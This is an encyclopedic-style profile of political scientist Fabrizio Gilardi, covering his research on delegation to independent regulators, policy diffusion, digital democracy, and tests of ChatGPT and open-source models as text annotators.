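# Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientist at the University of Zurich: career and research

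## Education, academic career and research on independent regulators

Fabrizio Gilardi (born 1975) is a Swiss political scientist and professor of policy analysis at the University of Zurich. Readers who follow artificial intelligence usually know him from a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which he and Emma Hoes found that stories about AI's existential risks do not distract people from the harms AI causes today. His early research, long before he turned to AI, dealt with telecoms regulators, food safety authorities and European governments' practice of creating public bodies they could not control.

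### Career

Gilardi comes from Lugano, in the Italian-speaking south of Switzerland, and left to study political science in Geneva. In *Political Whiz Kid*, a profile on the University of Zurich's news site, he told Stöcklin that he wanted to know how society functions. Gilardi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a BA from Geneva in 1997, an MA in European studies there in 1999, and a PhD from the University of Lausanne in 2004. According to the University of Zurich's *Curriculum vitae*, he worked at Lausanne as a teaching assistant while writing his thesis and as a lecturer from 2004 to 2007. He then spent a year as a visiting scholar at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs.

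Shortly after returning from Harvard in 2008, Gilardi heard at a meeting in Bern about an opening at the University of Zurich. Applications closed that day, and he wrote his letter on the train home. The university made him associate professor that year and full professor in 2015, and he ran its political science department from 2012 to 2020. He still works there, and in August 2026 the university advertised a Post-Doctoral position in his research group that runs until the end of 2029 (*Three-Year Post-Doctoral Research Position in the Research Group of Professor Fabrizio Gilardi*, 2026). His homepage lists him as co-founder and director of the Digital Democracy Lab, which studies digital technology in politics.

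Gilardi co-edited the *Journal of Public Policy* from 2014 to 2019. The federalism section of the American Political Science Association gave him its best paper award in 2017, and in 2021 he won the Rebecca Morton Award for the best article in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. In 2022 he shared a prize from the Swiss Association for Natural Language Processing. His largest grant, €2.5 million from the European Research Council, ran from 2021 to 2025. He also sits on the advisory committee of AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making.

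### Why politicians give power away

Gilardi wrote his dissertation, *Delegation in the regulatory state* (2004), under the political scientist Dietmar Braun. He studied the delegation of decision-making power from elected politicians to independent regulatory agencies, which are public bodies that regulate sectors such as telecoms or energy and that the law shields from direct government control. The United States had long had such agencies. Western Europe had only a few in the early 1980s, chiefly in finance, but by the end of the century it had them in every country and in many sectors.

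Under the usual theory of delegation, it makes little sense for a government to create an independent regulator. Someone who delegates a task should choose an agent with similar goals (political scientists call this the ally principle) and, where that isn't possible, monitor the agent closely. Gilardi (2007) pointed out in *The Same, But Different* that a government that creates an independent regulator deliberately gives up both safeguards. A wish for expert advice can't explain the regulator's independence either, since experts can work perfectly well inside a ministry that takes orders from a minister.

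One explanation for independent regulators is credibility. Gilardi illustrates the problem with an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to change its mind once voters live there, and it does. Investors in a newly opened telecoms or electricity market also have reason to doubt a government's promises. The government offers low taxes and fair rules to attract their money, but it is more tempted to break its word once they have built a cable network, which cannot be moved abroad. Investors who expect this stay away. Handing the rules to an agency the government does not control makes its promise easier to believe.

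Political uncertainty gives governments a different and less public-spirited motive for creating independent regulators. A government that expects to lose office can use them to keep its successor from changing policy. Gilardi cites an account of British telecoms reform in which Conservative ministers favoured independent regulators partly because Labour could not easily capture them. Such regulators also constrain the government that creates them, which matters little to a party facing a long spell in opposition but makes them a poor choice for one that loses often and returns quickly.

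Both arguments depend on how easily a country can change its laws. Political scientists count "veto players", the actors who must agree to any change, such as coalition parties or a second chamber. Gilardi found two opposite predictions in the literature. Having many veto players might make independence worth granting, because a later government could not easily revoke it, or unnecessary, because policy is stable anyway.

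The remaining explanation, which Gilardi called emulation, is that governments may have copied each other for reasons unrelated to solving a problem. Once most neighbouring countries have an independent regulator, having one is seen as normal for a modern state, and a minister who doesn't want one has to explain why.

### How to score a regulator

To test this, Gilardi needed to measure how independent regulators were, but good measures existed only for central banks. In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) adapted one of those. His index consists of 21 questions, in five groups, about an agency's legal rules. He scored each answer from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), averaged the scores within each group, and then averaged the five group scores. He conceded that any weighting would be arbitrary and chose equal weights as the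 simplest.

Take an invented telecoms regulator. Its head serves five years (0.60) and the cabinet as a whole makes the appointment (0.25). The cabinet can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67). The head may hold no other government office (1.00), can serve one further term (0.50), and must by law be independent (1.00). The average of these six answers is 0.67. If the same rules apply to the management board, the full calculation looks like this:

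| Group of questions | Rules of the invented agency | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | As above | 0.67 |
| Management board | Same rules as for the head | 0.67 |
| Relations with government and parliament | Independence stated in law (1.00); annual reports to government and to parliament, for information only (0.67 each); a specialised body can overturn decisions (0.67) | 0.75 |
| Finances and organisation | Budget from both the state and industry fees (0.50); audit by the court of accounts (0.67); free choice of internal structure (1.00); joint control of staffing with the government (0.50) | 0.67 |
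| Regulatory powers | Shared with the government (0.25) | 0.25 |

The five averages add up to 3.01, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.60. The regulatory powers group contains only one question, so that question counts for a fifth of the score. The agency's score would rise to 0.75 if it did not have to share its powers with the government, but would rise by little more than 0.01 if its head served nine years instead of five.

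In the 2002 article, Britain's telecoms regulator OFTEL scored 0.74 and its Belgian counterpart 0.36. Sectors regulated directly by a ministry, such as German electricity, scored 0. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, extended the exercise to 106 regulators in 17 countries (the fifteen EU members before the 2004 enlargement, plus Norway and Switzerland) and seven sectors: telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. He sent agency officials questionnaires that asked only about rules set out in statutes. The average score was 0.41, and no regulator scored above 0.83.

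The International Telecommunication Union used an adapted "Gilardi index" to compare telecoms regulators in the Spanish-speaking Americas in *Medición de la Independencia Formal de Autoridades Regulatorias en Telecomunicaciones* (2016).

### Which explanations held up

The credibility argument implies that regulators should be most independent where investors have most to lose, and Gilardi's results fit this. In his simplest model of the 106 regulators, with political conditions held constant, telecoms and electricity agencies scored 0.32 higher for independence than agencies for food safety, medicines and the environment, and finance and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher than that same group. These are large differences on a scale from 0 to 1, but the evidence is indirect because Gilardi had no measure of credibility itself and telecoms differs from food safety in other ways. The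 argument also cannot explain exceptions such as the Swedish medicines regulator (0.69) scoring well above the Spanish electricity regulator (0.44).

Gilardi had already narrowed the theory in 2002. Giandomenico Majone, the scholar most closely associated with the credibility argument, expected countries more exposed to the world economy to delegate more. Gilardi tested this on the 33 regulators then in his data and found no effect. Majone also expected the need for credibility to be the same in economic and social regulation, but the regulators' scores contradicted this too.

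Gilardi measured political uncertainty by what he called replacement risk, which multiplies how often governments fall by how much their party make-up varies. A country with short-lived but near-identical cabinets, like Italy in the late 1970s, therefore does not count as risky. He expected independence to rise with this risk and then fall again, because where parties constantly alternate in power, a government that makes an agency independent mostly constrains itself. The estimates fit this pattern, and in the simplest model independence peaks at a risk of about 0.39, on a measure that runs from 0.03 to 0.57 across the sample. Gilardi acknowledged as a weakness that he had to use each country's average risk over 1960–2000 rather than the risk in the year when the government created the agency.

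The theory was unclear about the effect of veto players, but Gilardi found that regulators were less independent in countries with many of them, so stable institutions seem to replace delegation. Research on central banks had found the reverse, and Gilardi confirmed the contradiction when he compared the two kinds of institution directly in 2007. Countries with many veto players tended to have more independent central banks and less independent regulators. Replacement risk also had opposite effects on the two. Since the institutions look alike and the same theories are supposed to explain both, those theories are missing something. Gilardi presented this as an unsolved puzzle.

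These comparisons don't explain why the agencies appeared when they did, so in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) followed 117 combinations of country and sector year by year from about 1950 to 2002. Governments created an agency in 77 of them. He estimated how various conditions changed the chance that a government without an agency would set one up. Opening a utility market to competition raised the chance, but only in countries with few veto players. A 1997 European directive, which required states that still owned telecoms companies to separate regulation from ownership, raised the chance from 0.03 to 0.42 in his estimates.

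The estimated chance that a government would create an agency also rose with the share of possible agencies in similar sectors that already existed. Other things equal, it was 0.03 when that share was 10 percent, 0.11 at 50 percent and 0.33 at 90 percent, though only the ratios mean much, because the levels depend on where the other variables are set. Gilardi took this as a sign of emulation working alongside the practical motives. The pattern suggests that governments were not deciding in isolation, but it is harder to say whether they were imitating each other. A count of existing agencies doesn't show what ministers thought of them, and any unmeasured pressure that grew over the same years would produce a similar pattern. Gilardi warned that the result was no evidence of learning, because a government that learns would give more weight to some experiences than to others.

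He combined the two lines of work in his book *Delegation in the Regulatory State* (Gilardi 2008), which kept all three explanations. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) suggested that credibility mattered less for whether a country created an agency than for how much independence the agency received. They now attributed the creation of agencies mainly to international diffusion. This was a step back from the 2005 estimates, in which market opening raised the chance that a country would create an agency. But it helps explain why independent agencies also spread to fields like food safety, where there are few investors to reassure.

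### Independence on paper and in practice

This work concerns the independence that regulators have by statute. A minister who cannot legally dismiss a regulator can still put informal pressure on one. In 2005, Gilardi wrote that independence in practice was probably more important than legal independence, and wondered whether the latter might be merely ceremonial. Hanretty (2008), in the review essay *Protecting Regulators*, noted that Gilardi had expressly set aside how independent the agencies were "in fact".

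Martino Maggetti, a political scientist who worked with Gilardi at Zurich, assessed how independent 16 European regulators were in practice. His measures included how often they were in contact with politicians, how much politicians influenced their budgets, and how many people moved between the agency and politics. He found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In the chapter he wrote with Gilardi, the legal scores account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the practical ones. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than their statutes implied, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less so. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate link between legal and practical independence, but they are enough to show that a legal score should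 not be read as a description of how an agency behaves.

Gilardi and Maggetti also acknowledged that the index was "to some extent arbitrary" and welcomed newer measures that derive the weights from the data. One of these, by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, correlated quite strongly with Gilardi's index.

Better weights would not settle whether independence leads to good regulation. The chapter cites Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice, had more than 2,500 staff, and failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Three years before the crisis, Gilardi wrote about whether independent agencies made any difference to policy: "In fact, we do not know, and we should be worried about that."

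## Research on how policies spread between governments

Gilardi's estimates for regulators suggested that governments were more likely to create an agency once others had done so, but they couldn't show why. He spent much of the following decade on that question. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's policy choices affect those of others. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, distinguished it from convergence, in which policies become more alike for any reason, including governments responding separately to the same problem. They also excluded coercion, such as the conditions that the International Monetary Fund attaches to its loans, because they take diffusion to mean that nobody is coordinating the spread, though not everyone in the field agrees. On their definition, the 1997 European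 directive that pushed governments to set up telecoms regulators would not count as diffusion.

### Learning, competition and emulation

Researchers usually distinguish three mechanisms: learning, competition and emulation. A government learns when it looks at how a policy has worked elsewhere. The political scientist Craig Volden found, for example, that US states were more likely to copy another state's health insurance programme for poor children if that state had insured more of them at low cost. Under competition, a government reacts to rivals to attract or keep resources, as when it cuts taxes because a neighbour has. Emulation, which Gilardi had already considered for regulators, means copying a policy because others regard it as appropriate. For instance, governments may come to respect human rights because the other members of an international organisation expect it.

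These ideas are much harder to separate in data than on paper. If a Swiss canton cuts its corporate tax a year after the canton next door, its government may have noticed that the neighbour's revenue went up, feared losing companies, or come to think of low taxes as normal. A dataset that records only who cut taxes and when would look the same in each case.

Maggetti and Gilardi checked how researchers had dealt with this in 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. They counted which indicator each study had used for which mechanism:

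| Indicator | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the policy elsewhere | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Joint membership of organisations or groups | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Policy success is the only indicator that points clearly to one mechanism, learning, but it accounts for only 18 of the 47 measurements of learning. Proximity could fit any of the three mechanisms. In three cases, researchers used success to measure emulation, which by definition does not depend on whether a policy works. The number of previous adopters, which is close to the measure Gilardi had used for regulators, does not capture social norms directly. Two researchers could therefore attribute the same pattern to different causes.

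The problem had eased only a little over time. When Maggetti and Gilardi split the articles at 2008, they found fewer distinct ways of measuring learning and competition in the later group, but slightly more ways of measuring emulation. They advised researchers to measure one mechanism well rather than several badly, and to redesign a study if the data for a good measure did not exist.

### Hospital payments

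Gilardi had already tried something like this in a project on health care reform. In *Learning From Others*, Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet (2009) tested only learning, and chose a hospital payment reform with a fairly clear purpose. Hospitals had traditionally received money after the fact, based on factors such as the number of beds and how long patients stayed. Under the new system, payers sort patients into groups, mainly by diagnosis, and pay a fixed sum for each group, which gives hospitals a reason to treat patients efficiently. Researchers at Yale developed the best-known version, and the American Medicare programme adopted it in 1983. It then spread widely. Germany adapted Australia's variant, and Switzerland planned to adapt Germany's.

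The study followed 19 OECD countries from 1980 to 2005 and recorded each year in which a national law introduced or revised such a payment system. To measure learning, the three researchers worked out what a government would have concluded from all the foreign evidence available at the time. For every country and year, they ran a regression across the other countries, relating the recent trend in public health spending to how long each country had used the system. A negative coefficient meant spending grew more slowly, or fell, where the system was in place. They gave more weight to precise estimates because a sensible government would trust a consistent pattern more than a noisy one.

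Foreign experience seemed to make no difference over the period as a whole, but its influence grew. In 1985 it had no effect on the chance of reform, while in 2000 a country was about 20 times more likely to reform if the evidence pointed to a marked fall in spending than if it pointed to a marked rise. Gilardi and colleagues had expected its influence to decline, because sociologists argue that early adopters weigh the evidence and later ones follow fashion. After seeing the result, they suggested that the experience of one or two pioneers isn't very informative, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence.

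That is plausible, but the factor of 20 compares two extremes, and the test assumes that ministers drew roughly the conclusions a regression would have given them. Countries were also more likely to reform when their own health spending was rising fast. Those with many veto players tended to reform later, though this result was less robust.

### Comparing pairs of governments

The hospital study lumped all foreign experience together. To examine whose example a government follows, Gilardi used the dyadic approach, which Volden had brought into diffusion research from the study of wars between states. Gilardi and Füglister's *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (2008) explains the approach with invented data on Swiss cantons. Each row describes a pair of governments in a given year, one as the possible receiver of a policy and the other as the possible sender. Every pair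 appears twice, so each government takes both roles. If Zurich switches in 2002 to a policy that Geneva already had, the Zurich–Geneva row counts as an imitation, but the Zurich–Schwyz row does not because Schwyz has a different policy.

Zurich may have adopted a policy that matches Geneva's without ever looking at Geneva. The researcher can only test whether such matches are more common under some conditions, for example when the policy has gone well for the government that had it first.

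### Who learns from what

In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010), Gilardi applied this approach to cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 OECD countries. Earlier studies had found only patchy evidence of learning, which he thought was because they assumed that all governments learn alike and learn only about whether a policy works. But governments also want to know whether a policy will make them lose the next election. They also start from different beliefs, so even rational governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A finance minister who is sure that tax cuts lose revenue needs more evidence to change her mind than one with no firm view.

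Benefit cuts suited the question because voters dislike them. In a 1996 survey in 13 OECD countries, only 22.5 percent of respondents on average wanted their government to spend less on unemployment benefits. For each pair of countries, Gilardi recorded whether one country (the receiver) cut benefits after the other (the sender) had done so in its latest completed electoral term. He then looked at how the sender had fared over that term, in both its unemployment rate and the vote for the party that led its government.

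Left governments responded to policy results and right governments to electoral results. With left parties in every ministry, the probability of imitation was about 7 percentage points higher if unemployment had fallen rather than risen in the country that had cut benefits. With right parties in every ministry, it was about 4 points higher if the government that had made the cuts had gained rather than lost electorally. Evidence on unemployment made no detectable difference to right governments, which seem to have been willing to cut benefits anyway. When Gilardi left these party differences out of the analysis, he detected no effect of either kind of result, which would explain why earlier studies found so little.

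Unexpectedly, left governments were less likely to copy a cut if the government that made it had done well in elections. Gilardi suggested that this reflects a trade-off. Only 18.7 percent of his observations combined good news on unemployment with good news on votes, so a left government that followed the evidence on jobs often had to disregard the evidence on elections. He also pointed out that learning is less appealing than it sounds if some governments pay more attention to a reform's electoral effects than to whether it works.

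The electoral finding is the more robust of the two. When Gilardi counted only cuts of more than 0.75 percentage points in the share of former pay that benefits replace, left and right governments no longer differed detectably in their response to unemployment, but they still differed in their response to elections. He had no data on governments' prior beliefs and assumed that these went along with ideology, so the study can't show whether left governments were harder to convince that cuts work or disliked them more.

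### How newspapers described smoking bans

All of these studies try to explain government decisions. But a government can pick up an idea from abroad and debate it for years without passing a law. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, therefore studied an earlier stage, which they called issue definition. At this stage, political actors describe an issue, its causes and who should act. A debate about health care will probably end differently if people see the problem as government interference in private life than if they see it as a lack of access to doctors.

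The three political scientists studied smoking bans in US states. The states acted at widely different times, and little was certain in advance about the bans' consequences. The researchers collected 560,229 articles published between 1996 and 2013 in 49 newspapers from 49 states, using a deliberately broad search for words such as "tobacco" and "smoker". The articles contained more than three million paragraphs, most of them unrelated to smoking bans. The researchers paid online workers to label about 10,000 paragraphs as relevant or irrelevant, then used the labels to train a program that sorted the rest. The program kept 52,675 paragraphs, fewer than 2 percent.

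They then used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Researchers do not specify the topics in advance. The model treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each paragraph as a mixture of topics whose shares add up to one. In an invented example, a paragraph is 70 percent about bars and restaurants and 30 percent about enforcement. If "customers" makes up 2 percent of the words in the first topic and 0.1 percent in the second, its expected share of the paragraph is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.43 percent. In practice, the program starts with the words and searches for the topic lists and shares that best fit them.

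Gilardi and colleagues used a structural topic model, which identifies topics and estimates how the share of each one varies with a paragraph's characteristics, such as its date or the state it comes from. They tried models with between 3 and 50 topics and settled on 12. They named the topics themselves after reading the fifty most probable words and the most typical paragraphs for each.

Gilardi and colleagues were most interested in how many other states had already adopted smoking bans. For each state, they calculated the share of adopters among the states it tends to follow, rather than simply counting neighbours. Other researchers had inferred which states tend to follow which from the spread of 187 policies, and many of these links were between states that don't share a border.

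As that share rose, newspapers wrote relatively less about bars and restaurants. Opponents had predicted that bans would ruin these businesses, but this had not happened. Newspapers wrote relatively more about casinos, where several studies had found real losses. They also gave more attention to enforcement and electoral politics, and less to tobacco companies and the technical details of regulation. Gilardi and colleagues saw this shift as learning, because all of these topics concern practical or political consequences that people can observe in other states.

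The test was lenient because they had not predicted which practical topics would grow and which would shrink, so a change in either direction counted as support. The shares also have to add up to one, so if one topic grows, others must shrink.

Their prediction about emulation was more specific, and it failed. They expected arguments about freedom and health to fade as bans spread, because people stop making an argument once everyone takes it for granted. Both kinds of argument held roughly steady, and freedom was the most common topic overall. Other states' experience seems to have changed what newspapers wrote about the effects of a ban, but not how often they wrote about the principles behind it.

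The topics also became more connected. When fewer than half of the relevant states had adopted bans, paragraphs about health tended to discuss freedom too, and paragraphs about regulation tended to discuss enforcement, but the two pairs were not linked to each other. Once most of these states had adopted bans, the topics formed a single network that joined practical, moral and political questions. The individual links were weak, partly because the method tends to separate topics.

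Gilardi and colleagues described their results as predictive and did not claim that bans in one state caused the changes in another. They also took no position on whether newspapers shape a debate or reflect it. They could not test whether a way of describing the issue spreads directly from state to state, because the model estimates all the topic shares at once and so cannot use other states' shares as an input.

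With the article, Gilardi nevertheless moved from asking which policies spread to asking how people describe a problem as policies spread. Earlier research on this had often relied on reading by hand. A well-known study of the death penalty, for example, used hand-coded abstracts from the *New York Times* to show that coverage had shifted from morality and constitutional law to the risk of executing innocent people. Automated text analysis let researchers do something similar for dozens of newspapers at once. They could also study issues on which few governments had passed laws yet, or whose laws were hard to compare. Gilardi's European Research Council grant was for a project called "Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy".

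## The Digital Democracy Lab and the first work with language models

Gilardi had turned to digital technology well before the smoking-ban article appeared. In 2016, as the University of Zurich was preparing its Digital Society Initiative, a research network on how digital technology affects society, he wrote *Digital Democracy* (Gilardi 2016), a paper on what political scientists could contribute. He argued that technology was changing election campaigns and the tools of government, might deepen political divisions, and threatened authoritarian regimes that could not control the internet. One of his examples was wecollect.ch, a new website on which Swiss left-wing groups gathered signatures for referendums, and he expected the right to copy it. He was more cautious about polarisation, and cited research suggesting that people had exaggerated social media's role in it.

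The paper also dealt with research methods. Social scientists had begun to use machine learning to analyse large collections of text, and to pay crowd-workers, who do small tasks online, to label the texts. Gilardi's department had these skills, but they were scattered across several projects and chairs, and he asked the university for a new professorship.

### What the lab built

In 2018 Gilardi founded the Digital Democracy Lab with Anita Gohdes and Lucas Leemann. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded it, and the European Research Council and the Digital Society Initiative later supported its work. Gilardi told Stöcklin that the lab would never have come about without the Initiative's network.

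Gilardi, Baumgartner and colleagues explained in *Building Research Infrastructures to Study Digital Technology and Politics* (2021) that researchers usually collect what they need for one project and stop when the money runs out. The next team then has to start again, and by that time users may have deleted some of the tweets. The lab therefore built a system that continuously collects tweets, newspaper articles and other political texts. A database spread over several servers stores the texts and checks them daily for errors and duplicates, and other programs can sort new documents by topic as they arrive. The university's IT service runs the servers, and the political scientists write the programs.

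Gilardi and colleagues estimated that one full-time post for a year might be enough to build such a system, and a part-time post to maintain it. They warned other researchers against collecting data just because it was easy. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, they only had to adapt their existing programs. They found that at its peak the virus featured in about 70 percent of Swiss newspaper articles, a higher share than on social media.

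The lab is still active. The university's page on the Digital Democracy Lab gives its dates as "2018 – present".

### The 2019 election

The Swiss parliamentary election of October 2019 was the lab's first big public test. Gilardi's team collected the social media accounts and website addresses of all of the roughly 4,600 candidates, which let them follow the campaign as it happened. Most candidates were on social media, mainly on Facebook, but Gilardi thought they used it unprofessionally. Younger candidates were hardly more visible online than older ones. In *Social Media im Wahlkampf 2019*, a talk given two weeks after the vote, Gilardi (2019) added that most candidates weren't on Twitter or Instagram, and that the Twitter campaign didn't get going until September. He also said it was very hard to know whether popularity on Twitter won anyone votes.

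The lab also carried out the media analysis for Selects, the national election study. According to FORS (2020), the research centre that runs Selects, this analysis covered social media for the first time, with 1,284 Twitter accounts and the Facebook pages of 261 candidates. The data on attention supported Swiss commentators' description of 2019 as a climate election, but not their description of it as a women's election. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Influx from the SP helps the Greens to win elections* reports that the "women's election" got substantial media attention only around the women's strike in June, although voters went on to elect a record share of women.

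### Who sets the agenda

The same system let Gilardi study agenda setting, the process that decides which issues get public and political attention. Because newspapers, parties and politicians all react to one another, *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) examined whose attention to an issue changed first, not just whether they discussed the same issues. The study used about 2.78 million articles from 84 newspapers, 6,500 tweets by parties and 210,000 tweets by politicians, all from 2018 and 2019, to calculate the daily share of attention each group gave to the environment, gender equality, Europe and immigration.

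As in the smoking-ban study, they trained programs to sort the texts, this time by issue. For the articles, they had a training set that the Swiss political yearbook *Année Politique Suisse* had already sorted by hand. Programs trained on newspapers did not work reliably on tweets, so the researchers built a separate training set from the 2,000 most common German and French hashtags. The resulting program did well on German tweets but much less well on French ones.

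They then estimated how far each group's attention to an issue on one day could be predicted from every group's attention over the previous week. In simplified form, the model is

Z(i, t) = α + Σₖ Σₚ β(k, p) · Z(k, t − p) + ε, with p running from 1 to 7.

Z(i, t) is group i's attention on day t, and β(k, p) measures how much group k's attention p days earlier helps to predict it. Attention is usually close to zero, with a few sharp peaks, so the researchers converted each share y into log(y / (1 − y)) before estimating the model. To make the results easier to interpret, they simulated a one-day jump in one group's attention from 0 to 10 percent and added up the other groups' responses over a week.

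Gilardi and colleagues had expected parties to lead newspapers, and both to lead individual politicians. Instead, influence ran about equally in both directions for nearly every pair and issue. The exception was the environment, where newspapers responded to parties more strongly than parties did to newspapers, by just over two percentage points. After a jump in parties' tweets about the environment, newspapers' attention to the issue rose by about 3 percentage points, or some 800 articles in an average week. The researchers suggested that the climate strikes had made parties' statements on the issue more newsworthy.

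They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, which came from one of twelve comparisons. The order of events doesn't prove influence either. If a party tweets about a climate march on Saturday and newspapers report on it on Monday, this counts in the model as the party influencing the newspapers, even if both were only reacting to the march.

A companion study, *Issue Ownership and Agenda Setting in the 2019 Swiss National Elections* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021), gives another reason for doubt. It covered only January to October 2019 and treated each party separately. This time parties led newspaper coverage on gender, the least discussed of the four issues, but not on the environment. The researchers concluded that events that neither parties nor media control may largely decide which issues dominate a campaign.

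### From attention to problem definition

In *Social Media and Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Switzerland* (2021), Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues measured attention to the "problem", the virus, separately from attention to two "solutions", face masks and contact-tracing apps. This went slightly further than counting articles about an issue, which shows how much attention the issue gets but not what people think is wrong.

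Gilardi's short book *Digital Technology, Politics, and Policy-Making* (2022) reviewed research on how technology affects political communication, participation and policy-making in liberal democracies. He compared this research to a sand castle, because it is hard to do and quick to decay. Technology companies control much of the data and keep changing their platforms, so a finding may be out of date by the time a journal prints it. But better data would not end the political arguments. Many politicians agree that technology companies cause problems but disagree about what the problems are. For instance, some people see facial recognition as a dangerous tool of state surveillance, and others see it as a way to find missing children. Gilardi argued that researchers should study how people compete to define these problems, as he had begun to do with smoking bans.

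It was also the subject of his European Research Council project, PRODIGI, which asked how an issue becomes a political problem. Gilardi, in *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy (PRODIGI)*, set out four objectives:

- to develop a theory of problem definition that takes account of digital technology;
- to develop computer-based methods for measuring how people define problems;
- to apply them to debates about digital technology and democracy in the United States and Germany;
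- to test in survey experiments whether the way people describe a problem changes opinions about it.

The second objective required a lot of labelled text. A keyword search can find tweets about content moderation, which is social media companies' practice of checking posts and removing or flagging some of them. But it can't reliably separate tweets that treat moderation as a solution to hate speech from tweets that treat it as a threat to free speech, since both sides use many of the same words. A program trained on labelled examples can do better, but it needs many of them, and a new issue or set of categories usually requires labelling new ones. PRODIGI planned to cover social media posts, news, press releases, parliamentary debates and party manifestos. For content moderation alone, Gilardi's team had collected 2.6 million tweets and 980,000 newspaper articles.

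Researchers got labels mainly by training research assistants, who were careful but expensive, or by hiring cheap but less reliable crowd-workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

### ChatGPT as an annotator

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, Gilardi and two members of his team began testing whether it could annotate text in place of crowd-workers. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), funded by PRODIGI, compared the two on 6,183 tweets and news articles. The team gave both the instructions it had written for its research assistants, three political science students. ChatGPT worked "zero-shot", without first being trained on labelled examples.

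The simplest task was to decide whether a text was relevant to content moderation or, for tweets by members of the US Congress, to politics. The annotators also sorted tweets into six topics and judged whether the writer wanted to keep or repeal Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. They identified frames too, first by deciding whether a text presented moderation as a problem or a solution, and then by choosing from a list of 14 policy frames. Not every task applied to every set of texts.

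The researchers measured accuracy by how often a label matched the research assistants' label. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd-workers', though it did not win on every task. Its own accuracy in judging relevance varied a good deal:

| Texts | Number | ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about content moderation, 2020–2021 | 2,382 | 70% |
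| Tweets by members of Congress, 2017–2022 | 1,856 | 83% |
| News articles about content moderation, 2020–2021 | 1,606 | 81% |
| Tweets about content moderation, January 2023 | 339 | 59% |

Gilardi and colleagues included the 2023 tweets in case the older ones were in ChatGPT's training data. The score of 59 percent is not much better than chance, since there were two possible answers. The researchers attributed the low score to their instructions, which gave no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users, a type ChatGPT often misclassified.

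They also measured how often two annotators gave a text the same label. Two crowd-workers agreed 56 percent of the time and two research assistants 79 percent. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91 percent of the time at its default setting and 97 percent when the researchers lowered the randomness of its answers. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between people who judged the text separately, because one model can easily repeat the same mistake.

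The accuracy figures also have limits. The researchers scored only texts on which both research assistants had agreed, which probably left out many of the hardest ones. They also treated the assistants' labels as correct, so the study could not show that ChatGPT was better than trained people.

ChatGPT cost less than a third of a cent per label, about thirty times less than MTurk. At that rate, a researcher could have labeled each of the 2.6 million content moderation tweets once for under $8,000, instead of well over $200,000 on MTurk. Gilardi and colleagues suggested that researchers might now be able to label entire collections rather than samples.

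### Criticism and open-source models

The version they had used, GPT-3.5, belonged to a company that could change or withdraw it at any time. Other researchers might then be unable to repeat the work, and they could not inspect the model to find out why its answers had changed. Sending texts to an outside company could also raise data protection problems.

Gilardi's team quickly tested open-source models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers. In July 2023 they reported in *Open-Source Large Language Models Outperform Crowd Workers and Approach ChatGPT* that such models were better than crowd-workers, although ChatGPT was still best at most tasks. They then tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples. In *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (2024), Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues found that fine-tuned open-source models could match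 or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when those models were given no examples (zero-shot), but not a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning worked better than putting a few examples in the instructions, though researchers first needed a fairly modest amount of reliably labelled text.

Other researchers doubted that language models were the right tool. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models on tweets by US news organisations. One task was to identify political tweets. The other was to identify tweets containing an "exemplar", a person mentioned in connection with the story, such as someone affected by it or a passer-by giving an opinion. Most models did well on the first task and much worse on the second. With one set of instructions, GPT-4 found only about a tenth of the tweets that contained exemplars.

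People had little trouble with either task, as the research assistants agreed about equally often on both. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT had tended to do better where people agreed more, but this result shows that researchers can't rely on human agreement to predict where a model will fail. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues got the most consistent performance from a classifier based on DistilBERT, a much smaller and freely available model, which they had trained on their own labelled tweets. It had the advantage of learning from hundreds of examples, while the chatbots got a few at most, but a researcher choosing a method can give it the same advantage. An earlier version of the article, *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators*, advised against using ChatGPT for substantive annotation in social science. The 2025 version advised caution and answered the question in its new title with "Sometimes".

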